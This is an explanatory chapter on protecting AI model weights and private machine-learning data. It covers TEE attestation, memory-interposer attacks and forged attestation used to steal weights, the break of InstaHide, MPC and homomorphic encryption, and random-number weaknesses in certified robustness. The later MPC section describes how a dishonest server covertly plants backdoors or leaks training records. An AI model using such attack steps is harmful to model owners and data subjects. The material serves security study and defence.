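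A thief can also target the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design for running secret models on someone else's computers, describes what could happen if he takes over an administrator's cloud account. He finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's policy to give himself permission, and asks the service to decrypt. He doesn't need a copy of the second key, which never leaves the service, because the service uses it for him.

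### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator.

The first is isolation. An operating system can normally read the memory of every program it runs, but the processor blocks it from reading memory that belongs to a TEE. The processor also turns off the debugging tools used to inspect running programs. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

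The second is memory encryption. Most of a server's memory sits on separate modules that plug into the motherboard. The processor encrypts the TEE's data before sending it to these modules and decrypts it on the way back, with a key that stays inside the chip.

The third is attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash, called a measurement, with an attestation key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A remote party can check the certificate and the signature, then compare the measurement with the expected value.

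### Releasing the key only to attested software

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key service uses attestation to decide who gets the data key:

1. The server starts a small loader program inside a TEE and gives it the encrypted weights.
2. The loader generates a temporary pair of keys. It asks the processor for a signed report that contains both the loader's measurement and the new public key.
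3. The loader sends the report and the wrapped data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
5. If both are correct, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the loader's public key and sends it back.
6. The loader decrypts the data key, then uses it to decrypt the weights inside the TEE.

The public key has to be inside the signed report because all these messages pass through the untrusted server. Otherwise, the server could substitute its own public key and decrypt the data key sent in reply, much like an intruder in the middle of an unauthenticated key exchange.

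A correct measurement shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Someone has to read the loader's source code to make sure it doesn't leak the weights, and confirm that the approved program was built from that code. One way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the code and check that they get identical files. When a developer finds a flaw in an old loader, they have to remove that loader from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could start it, obtain the key through it, and exploit the flaw.

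The stolen administrator account remains a problem, because anyone who can edit the list can approve a program that leaks the weights. The developer could run the key service on his own machines, out of reach of the cloud account, but would then have to build and defend it himself. He could also put the key service inside a TEE, so that even his staff never hold the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

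Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes confidential inference as technology the company was researching and building, so the design doesn't show how Anthropic protects its models today.

### Including the GPU

Large models run on GPUs or similar accelerators, which are separate chips with their own memory. A TEE on the main processor does little to protect the weights if they are then sent unencrypted to a GPU that the operator can inspect.

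Some GPUs, starting with NVIDIA's H100, can form their own TEE. In the strictest version, the GPU obtains the data key itself and the main processor only passes along encrypted data. In a simpler version, the loader decrypts the weights in the processor's TEE, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends them across. This version requires both TEEs to be secure.

If a GPU lacks such features, the operator can configure the server so that only the TEE may use the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because the weights travel unencrypted between the TEE and the GPU.

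NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the processor's TEE controls Blackwell's memory isolation and checks its code. A break in Intel's or AMD's protection can therefore expose a model that runs on an NVIDIA chip.

### Why encrypted memory leaked secrets

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

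| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost | Protections broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

All three exploit the fact that server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the data's address. Including the address avoids the worst leak of ECB mode, since equal blocks at different addresses have different ciphertexts. But if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times.

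As with the votes encrypted in ECB mode, an attacker who learns the plaintext of a ciphertext at a given address can recognise it whenever the same ciphertext reappears there. By collecting more of these pairs, he can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their plaintexts without the key.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, prevented this by varying the encryption with every write. But the processor had to track a changing number for each block, and a terabyte of memory contains about 16 billion 64-byte blocks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up the older protections when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

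### From repeated ciphertexts to a signing key

Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel server's attestation key, the most valuable secret in its memory, by observing the server produce a single signature.

Each elliptic-curve signature requires a new secret number, k. The signing software works through k a few bits at a time, fetching one entry from a small table for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry. When the software later fetched an entry, they matched its ciphertext to the recorded ones and learned that part of k.

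Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key from the signature. The two numbers in a signature, r and s, satisfy

s × k = h + r × d (mod n)

where h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key, and n is a fixed public number. Only k and d are secret. With small numbers, suppose that n = 23, r = 4, s = 3 and h = 10, and that the attacker has learned that k = 5. The left side is 15, so 4 × d must leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 23. That gives d = 7, because 28 = 23 + 5.

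Battering RAM's interposer instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can copy a piece of ciphertext and put it back later. The processor decrypts the old data as if it were current, because nothing in the ciphertext indicates its age. According to Intel (2025), this lets an attacker read and change any memory that SGX protects. The same team had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the new attack shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

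Each attacker must install the interposer by hand. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which a TEE is supposed to withstand. The skills and equipment needed are modest. Chuang and colleagues used tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

A thief who wants a company's weights doesn't have to touch any of the company's servers. He can buy a genuine Intel server, extract its attestation key at home, and do the following:

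1. He writes a false report on an ordinary computer. It contains the measurement of the company's approved loader and a public key of his own.
2. He signs the report with the stolen attestation key and sends it to the company's key service with the wrapped data key.
3. The key service finds a valid signature from a genuine chip and an approved measurement, so it sends him the data key.

The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key service, but trusted execution environments are meant to protect weights from an attacker who has both. If the key service accepts reports from any genuine chip, the attack works even when the real loader and the company's own servers have no flaws.

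Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the forgery with keys from fully updated Intel machines. They also attacked dstack, software for running applications in TEEs. They presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, without needing to break the GPU, and ran a language model interface that passed every check with no TEE protection.

Researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips, but not AMD's own attestation key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on an older AMD chip, EPYC Milan.

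### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel says that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, that it had said so in 2021, and that it won't list WireTap or Battering RAM as security flaws. Intel takes the same position on TEE.fail in a second notice (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks.

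An update couldn't fix the problem because the encryption is built into the chip. Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its newer server chips, against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode detects altered memory, so it can't detect an interposer that only records traffic.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that trusts its data centre and worries about hackers. Isolation and memory encryption still protect the weights from someone who breaks into a server over the internet, because that person can't attach an interposer to it. The company still has to make sure its key service rejects reports signed with keys stolen elsewhere.

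A hardware guarantee that excludes physical attacks is much less reassuring for a company that doesn't trust its cloud provider. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model, the parties don't trust one another, and a main purpose of the design is to keep the provider from seeing the weights. But the provider owns the building and the servers, so such a guarantee offers no firm protection against the provider itself.

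A single dishonest employee would find a physical attack harder to carry out than the provider would. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an engineer who builds systems with TEEs, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. An intruder would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a working server and get the data out without anyone noticing. The post estimates that the attack itself takes about 15 minutes and costs about $1,000, so protection depends on those guards and checks, which a provider attacking its own customer would control.

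A state could also recruit a technician, tamper with servers before delivery, or legally compel the provider to cooperate. The forum post emphasises national security letters, which are secret demands that the US government sends to companies. These letters cover only certain customer records, so a government would need another legal power to demand weights. The post also speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of root keys that a government could demand. There is no public evidence that any state has done this, but a stolen frontier model would be worth far more than any of these attacks would cost.

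### Changes in 2026

The hardware has not been fixed. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for new memory encryption is not realistic as of 2026. Most new research is instead on proving who has physical control of a machine.

Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement from a cloud provider that a particular processor belongs to it. The statement identifies the processor by the unique number in its attestation certificate, and the key service checks the statement along with the ordinary attestation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) set out a draft format for these statements in July. Intel has also released the first version of a tool that extracts the identity numbers, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel, a moderator of Intel's discussion board.

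This stops the thief with a second-hand server. Intel's certificate ties the key he stole to his own processor, whose number isn't on the provider's list. He can't change the number without invalidating the certificate, so he would have to attack one of the listed machines.

Intel's format works only with Intel chips. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same job for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and lets any organisation sign certificates for its own machines. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke the machine's certificate without waiting for the chip's manufacturer. In tests, checking the extra certificate took about five milliseconds.

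According to the forum post, attestations from AWS and Microsoft's Azure showed that a machine belonged to the provider, but those from Google's ordinary TDX machines did not. Someone could run Google's published firmware on their own server and produce an attestation that looked the same as one from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a solution.

These statements are only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs them. A provider that attacks its own servers can keep signing statements about them, so the developer still has to trust the provider.

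### RAND's security levels

TEEs are only one part of the most influential plan for protecting weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues' *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

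| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Some of the report's most urgent recommendations need no special hardware. Developers should keep copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people access them, and make it hard for anyone with legitimate access to copy them off those systems.

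SL4 and SL5 call for TEEs when suitable ones are available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of the requirements, the TEE must resist physical attacks, the encryption key must never leave it, and experts must have audited and signed its code. Intel and AMD acknowledge that their server processors don't resist physical attacks. A developer who wants to reach SL4 today has to compensate with guards, locked cages and tamper detection.

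Thiergart and colleagues combine several such measures in their March 2026 draft standard for SL5. They assume an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Systems that use the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each inside a single guarded building with no connection to outside networks. The accelerators run only signed code and must detect tampering, and critical operations need approval from two people. The draft's organisers want developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, but some of the required hardware doesn't exist yet.

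### Limiting what can leave

The draft also sets a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which would slow down even a thief who had defeated the encryption undetected. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and 93 days at one megabit per second. The developer has to leave a wide margin, because a thief could compress the weights first. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would cut the 93 days to 23, though it would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

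The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. One megabit per second can carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text, which might suit a research team but not a chatbot with millions of users. The standard is mainly intended for models a company uses internally, for example to automate its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

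Limiting data volume doesn't stop someone from learning about the weights through the model's answers, and it does even less to protect the knowledge needed to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to that knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it. The knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

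## InstaHide, an encryption of training images that failed

Like encrypted weights, encrypted training data has to be decrypted before an ordinary chip can use it. Several hospitals might want to train a model on their combined scans without showing the scans to one another or to the company that runs the training. InstaHide, published in 2020 by researchers mainly at Princeton University, seemed to offer a way to do this with little extra computation. It scrambled images so that people couldn't recognise them but a neural network could still learn from them.

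Researchers call this approach instance encoding. The owner transforms each training example, and anyone can then train an ordinary model on the results.

### How InstaHide encodes an image

To encode a private image x1, the method of Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, mixes it with a second private image x2 and several images p1, p2, … from a large public collection. If k is the total number of images in the mixture, the encoding is

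e = σ ∘ (λ1·x1 + λ2·x2 + λ3·p1 + … + λk·p(k−2))

The λs are random positive weights that add up to 1. The mask σ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each colour value in the image, and ∘ means multiplying two lists item by item. Here are four pixels with k = 4, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| | Weight | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private image 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
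| Private image 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Public image 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Public image 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mixture | | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.43 |
| Random mask | | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Encoding | | −0.31 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.43 |

The owner mixes the labels using the same weights. If the first private image shows a cat and the second a dog, the encoding's label is 0.4 cat and 0.3 dog. In each training pass through the dataset, the owner encodes every image again, choosing new images to mix it with, new weights and new signs.

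On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a model trained on encodings with k = 6 classified 89.8 percent of images correctly, compared with 94.8 percent for normal training. Encoding added less than 5 percent to the training time.

Huang and colleagues estimated InstaHide's security by counting the possibilities an attacker would have to try. Each mixture includes four images from a public set of about 10^7, which gives about 10^28 combinations. A small colour image with 3,072 values has 2^3072 possible masks.

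### How the attack works

The attack that Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, developed does neither. It works as follows:

1. **Cancel the sign flips.** The attacker replaces every number with its absolute value, so the encoding above becomes 0.31, 0.12, 0.20, 0.43.
2. **Group the encodings.** He trains a neural network on encodings of other images until it can tell whether two encodings share a private image. He compares every pair and collects similar encodings into one group per private image. Since each encoding contains two private images, he then assigns it to the two groups it fits best.
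3. **Read the weights.** The mixed labels reveal λ1 and λ2. If both images have the same label, he knows only the sum and splits it equally.
4. **Solve for the originals.** He looks for the private images that best explain all the encodings.

The first step works because a random sign carries no information. Flipping signs at random would perfectly hide a bit written as +1 or −1, like a one-time pad, because the sign is all that distinguishes the two values. But a pixel value also has a magnitude, which the mask leaves visible. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that flipping signs at random is equivalent to keeping only absolute values.

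In the second step, the network classified 91 percent of the test pairs correctly. A second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group at once, raised this to 96 percent. The attack can tolerate the remaining errors because each private image appears in many encodings.

The last step is easiest to see without public images or sign flips. Suppose two encodings mix the same two private images, whose values at some pixel are a and b:

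0.6a + 0.4b = 0.40
0.3a + 0.7b = 0.25

Only a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 satisfy both equations. In a larger dataset, every encoding supplies another equation for each pixel. The public images add a different error to each equation, but the errors mostly cancel out over many encodings.

The missing signs make the equations harder to solve directly. The attacker therefore starts with guesses for the private images and uses gradient descent to adjust them until they account for as much of the encodings as possible. He can't recover every pixel exactly, but the recovered images are easy to recognise.

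### The public challenge

Huang and colleagues had invited researchers to attack 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, 50 for each image, made with k = 6. Carlini and colleagues recovered recognisable versions of all 100.

The leaderboard in Huang and colleagues' *InstaHide Challenge* (2020) lists the attack's running time as 2 hours on a graphics processor and 2 hours on an ordinary processor, plus 10 hours on a graphics processor to train the comparison network. In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (2020), Nicholas Carlini put the cost of renting the hardware at less than $20.

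The team also found a second attack. The challenge software had chosen the masks with an ordinary random number generator instead of a cryptographically secure one, so the researchers could reproduce the generator's output and undo the sign flips after about 120 hours of processor time. Carlini points out that this attack would have failed if the designers had published absolute values, because the signs could not have been recovered.

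Mixing in more images doesn't help. As k grows, the errors from the public images average out better, which improves the main attack, and the trained model gets worse.

Releasing only one encoding of each image prevents the grouping step, but Carlini and colleagues had another attack for an attacker who knows the public collection. A neural network guesses the missing signs, and the attacker finds the public images that most resemble the mixture and subtracts them. In a test with k = 4 and 9,900 public images, this identified all three public images in 69 percent of mixtures. InstaHide's security in this setting therefore depends partly on the attacker not knowing the public collection.

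Another possible repair was to alter each private image slightly before every encoding, for example by cropping or rotating it. Luo, Xiao and colleagues found that this defeated the original attack, then developed a new attack on the repaired version (*A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, 2021).

### Why no encoding of this kind can be fully secret

Carlini and colleagues also proved that no useful instance encoding can meet the usual standard for encryption. They adapted the indistinguishability game to whole datasets. The attacker picks two datasets that differ in one example, whose label is the same in both, and has to tell which dataset the challenger encoded.

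The proof relies on the fact that a model can learn from the encoded data. If the labels in one dataset follow some rule and the labels in another follow the opposite rule, an attacker can train a model on either encoding and see which rule the model learned, so he can nearly always tell the two apart.

We can turn the first dataset into the second by replacing one example at a time. The attacker's test gives very different results at the start and the end, so at least one replacement must change the result by a measurable amount. The attacker can use the datasets just before and after that replacement to win the game more often than chance. The full proof adds steps to keep the labels in both datasets consistent with a single rule.

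For n training examples, the resulting advantage is at least about 1/(3n), or 0.3 percent for 100 images. This advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. A second theorem gives a much larger advantage against schemes that encode images separately from labels, as InstaHide does, if models can learn many different properties from the encodings. The attacker trains a classifier for each property and checks which candidate image matches the classifiers' outputs.

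The practical attack is the main evidence against InstaHide, because neither theorem shows that an attacker can reconstruct a picture. An encoding could fail this game and still hide most of what matters to a patient.

### The designers' reply

In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues accepted that the attack had recovered their challenge images with high fidelity, but gave two main reasons for doubting that it would work in realistic settings.

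First, the attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size. Ten times as many images would take about a thousand times as long, or roughly 2,000 hours on a graphics processor. That would still cost only a few thousand dollars at the prices Carlini used, but attacking a million images would be far from practical. This limits the published attack, though someone may find a faster one.

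The second is that the challenge gave attackers the encodings. In federated learning, participants train on their own computers and share only gradients, the changes to the model's weights calculated from their data. An attacker would first have to recover the encodings from the gradients, but then the protection would come from the gradients, not from InstaHide. The paper's own security argument assumes that the attacker has all the encodings, and the attack shows that the images are exposed under that assumption.

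The revised paper also says that InstaHide was never meant to be as strong as RSA. Carlini objects that the designers said so only after the attack. The designers told the Bell Labs Prize committee about the attack, and InstaHide still won second place.

### No definition and no reduction

The paper never defined what an attacker should be unable to learn. Without a definition, nobody could prove InstaHide secure or show conclusively that it wasn't, until the challenge set a specific task. The paper called encodings of different images "indistinguishable" based on plots and a statistical test, but testing a few chosen statistics can't rule out that a neural network could find a different pattern.

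InstaHide also lacked a reduction, a proof that breaking it would mean solving a problem believed to be hard. Huang and colleagues did connect it to a hard problem, in which someone receives a long list of vectors and the sum of a few of them and has to find which ones were added. The connection had two gaps:

- It concerned the worst case, in which an "image" can be any list of numbers. A problem can be very hard for some lists and easy for photographs.
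- It covered only attackers who try to identify the public images. The main attack treats those images as noise, so breaking InstaHide doesn't require solving the hard problem.

InstaHide users also had no reliable way to increase security. Users of a sound cipher can choose a longer key, but increasing k, the obvious setting to change in InstaHide, made the main attack more effective.

### Secure multi-party computation

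Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs. The standard goal, as given in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), is that no party learns anything about the others' inputs beyond what the output reveals.

Many systems use secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. Suppose two hospitals want to know how many patients they have in total with a rare disease. One has 34 and the other 52. Each splits its number into two shares that add up to it, keeping only the last two digits, and sends one share to each of two servers:

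| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital's shares | 78 | 56 | 34 |
| Second hospital's shares | 19 | 33 | 52 |
| Sum of the shares | 97 | 89 | 86 |

Each server adds the shares it holds, and combining the two results gives 86, the correct total. The first server has seen only 78 and 19, which the hospitals could have picked whatever their patient numbers were. As with a one-time pad, no amount of computing power would let the server work out the patient numbers from its shares. But the two servers could recover them by pooling their shares, so the hospitals have to trust them not to collude.

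Multiplying a shared number by a known one is just as easy, because each server multiplies its own share. Multiplying two secrets takes more work. In one common method, the servers start with shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product, w. To multiply x = 6 by y = 7 using u = 4, v = 9 and w = 36, they do the following:

1. They reveal x − u = 2 and y − v = −2. These differences give nothing away, because u and v are random and the servers use them only once.
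2. They calculate shares of w + 2v − 2u − 4, which equals 36 + 18 − 8 − 4 = 42.

The second step only adds shares and multiplies them by known numbers, so neither server learns x or y. But every multiplication of two secrets uses up prepared random numbers and requires messages between the servers. A language model also contains functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and computing them takes many rounds of messages.

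### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted data without the key. The user encrypts a question, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and the user decrypts the answer.

In the CKKS scheme, which many private language model systems use, a ciphertext has two parts, a and b. Here a is random and

b = −a × s + m + e (mod Q)

where s is the secret key, m is the message, e is a small random error called noise, and Q is a large number called the modulus. Anyone with the key can compute a × s + b, which gives m + e. For a small example, let s = 7 and Q = 1,000,000, and multiply each message by 100 before encryption to leave room for the noise:

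| | Message | a | Noise | b | Decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ciphertext | 3 | 251 | 2 | 998,545 | 302, or 3.02 |
| Second ciphertext | 4 | 906 | 3 | 994,061 | 403, or 4.03 |
| Sum of the two | 7 | 1,157 | 5 | 992,606 | 705, or 7.05 |

The server adds the ciphertexts part by part without knowing s, and the noise adds up too. Multiplying ciphertexts is more complicated, but in effect it multiplies 302 by 403 to get 121,706. Dividing by 100 to return to the original scale gives about 1,217, which represents 12.17 instead of 12. The error is much larger than in either input.

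That division also shrinks the modulus from 1,000,000 to 10,000. Another multiplication by 302 would give 367,534, which is too large for the new modulus. To continue the calculation, the server needs bootstrapping, a slow procedure that restores a large modulus. Real systems start with a far larger modulus, but a language model has so many layers that these systems still have to bootstrap repeatedly.

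The noise also makes the scheme secure. Without it, an attacker who knew a few messages could find s with simple algebra. Real systems replace a and s with polynomials that have tens of thousands of coefficients, and recovering the key then means solving a lattice problem called ring learning with errors. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, chose their parameters to give 128-bit security assuming this problem is hard, but InstaHide had no comparable basis for choosing k.

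### What this costs for a language model

Ordinary graphics processors can generate dozens of tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the cryptographic methods are thousands of times slower. The multi-party figures below are earlier benchmarks that *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites. The homomorphic figures come from Park and colleagues and from Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*.

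| Method | Model | Hardware | Time per token | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | LLaMA-7B | not stated | about 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| MPC with homomorphic encryption (BumbleBee) | LLaMA-7B | ordinary processors | about 8 minutes | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption (Park and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 graphics processors | 33 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Homomorphic encryption (Kanpak and Unat) | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 graphics processor | 544 seconds | 15 hours |

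The last column leaves out the time to process the prompt, which was 85 seconds for Park and colleagues and 77 minutes for Kanpak and Unat. Park and colleagues encrypted only the last 128 tokens of prompts up to 4,096 tokens long, assuming the rest wasn't sensitive. Kanpak and Unat's system is slow for such a small model partly because the server also chooses each token under encryption, so the user's computer doesn't have to take part after every token.

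Such figures are hard to compare. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had been tested under matching conditions. The largest model any of the systems had run with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. Das, Azad and Saxena project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need minutes to hours per token.

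A trusted execution environment usually adds less than 7 percent to the running time, but the user has to trust the hardware. The heavy computation required by the alternatives also explains why researchers keep proposing scrambling methods that need little computation. Das and colleagues report that in 2026 attackers recovered weights from systems that hid them by shuffling, and reconstructed inputs from systems that split a model between the user and the server.

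### When a server breaks the rules

A security proof for MPC applies only to the type of attacker it assumes. A passive attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages he receives, while an active attacker can send anything. Protecting against active attackers makes a system slower, so many systems, including *FuseFSS* (2026), a recent two-server design for language models, guarantee security only against passive ones. Some researchers defend this choice by arguing that a company wouldn't risk its reputation by cheating, because the damage to the model would reveal the cheating.

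Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* that a server can cheat without causing obvious damage. In the multiplication above, a server can change the result from 42 to 47 by adding 5 to its share of the product, without knowing either secret. A passively secure protocol doesn't check for such changes.

To plant a backdoor in a simple classifier, the dishonest server does the following:

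1. It trains a similar model on its own data.
2. It calculates how poisoned examples would change that model's weights.
3. During the joint training, it adds those changes as errors to the multiplications that produce the gradient.

In tests, the backdoor worked almost every time, and the classifier's average accuracy fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points. A different version took over a single neuron in small neural networks and reduced accuracy by at most 4 points.

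Another attack revealed whose records were in the training data. The server made the model treat a chosen record as if it had the wrong label, which left a stronger trace in the weights. For a simple classifier trained on Texas hospital data, the attacker could normally identify 3 percent of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of other records. With the wrong labels, the attacker identified 76 percent.

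The server could even recover a whole training image by multiplying that image's influence on the last training step by 10,000, which effectively copied the image into the weights. For the simple classifier, the recovered pixels were off by an average of 1.7 percent of the full range. But the model's accuracy dropped to that of random guessing, so this attack would be obvious.

Actively secure protocols prevent all these attacks. Protecting only the calculation of the model's output probabilities, which takes less than 1 percent of the computing time in one system, would require fewer resources. It would stop the attacks that exaggerate a record's influence, but not the backdoors. The researchers ran their experiments in a simulator with small models, partly because training under MPC requires so many resources, and they expect the attacks to work on larger models too.

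Homomorphic encryption has a similar limit. It stops the server from reading a question, but doesn't by itself prove that the server ran the promised model. Neither homomorphic encryption nor MPC controls what the output reveals. If hospitals train a model under MPC and then publish it, someone may still be able to extract a patient's scan that the model memorised. Reducing that risk requires a separate protection, such as differential privacy.

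## Random numbers in robustness certificates and private training

One of the attacks on InstaHide worked because the challenge software used an ordinary random number generator, whose output the attackers could reproduce. Most machine learning software uses similar generators, which are good enough for shuffling training data. But two mathematical guarantees depend on the quality of the random numbers. One certifies that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. The other, differential privacy, limits what a model reveals about any one person in its training data.

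### Ordinary and secure generators

Programs usually calculate random numbers from a starting value, the seed. A simple generator might multiply the previous number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. With a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. The numbers look irregular, but anyone who knows the rule and sees one of them can calculate the rest. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which is useful for repeating an experiment exactly.

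Ordinary generators in real software have a much larger internal state, but an observer can often still work it out. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default, stores 624 numbers of 32 bits each. It produces each output by scrambling the bits of one of these numbers in a fixed way that anyone can reverse. Someone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can therefore rebuild the whole state and predict every later output.

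A cryptographically secure generator prevents such predictions. Developers can build one by running AES in counter mode under a secret random key and using the keystream as the random numbers. Operating systems also provide a secure generator, which they seed from unpredictable physical events such as the timing of keystrokes.

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined the generators in popular machine learning libraries. None of these defaults is cryptographically secure:

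| Library | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, on ordinary processors | Mersenne Twister | Usually the operating system |
| PyTorch, on graphics processors | Philox | Operating system |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | Chosen by the user |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system |

Philox also encrypts a counter, but its designers weakened the cipher to make it faster. A secure seed doesn't make any of these generators secure, because an attacker may be able to work out the state from the output without guessing the seed.

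### Randomised smoothing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Randomised smoothing defends against such changes by classifying many noisy copies of the input and taking the most common answer. If nearly all the copies get the same answer, a small change to the input can't alter the result, because the noisy copies of the changed input would have almost the same distribution.

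The method also calculates how large a change the answer can withstand. This distance is the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 because 99 percent of a normal distribution lies below 2.326 standard deviations above the average. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then

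R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

We measure the size of a change to an image by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A small colour image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who stays within a radius of 1.16 could change every value by about 0.02, which is hard to see, or change a single value from 0 to 1.

Nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the software estimates them. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, used these settings:

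1. Classify 100 noisy copies to find the most common answer.
2. Classify another 10,000 copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Calculate a cautious lower estimate of pA, which has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being too high.
4. Use 1 − pA as the estimate of pB and calculate the radius. If pA isn't above one half, give no answer.

### Certificates from tampered noise

The 0.1 percent figure assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues tested what happens if an attacker controls only the random number generator.

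They first replaced the bell curve with other distributions. Noise spread evenly over a fixed range made the radius at least 1.5 times too large for 35 percent of the images they compared. But a user would probably notice this attack, because of the 374 images the classifier had previously classified correctly, it now classified only 128 correctly.

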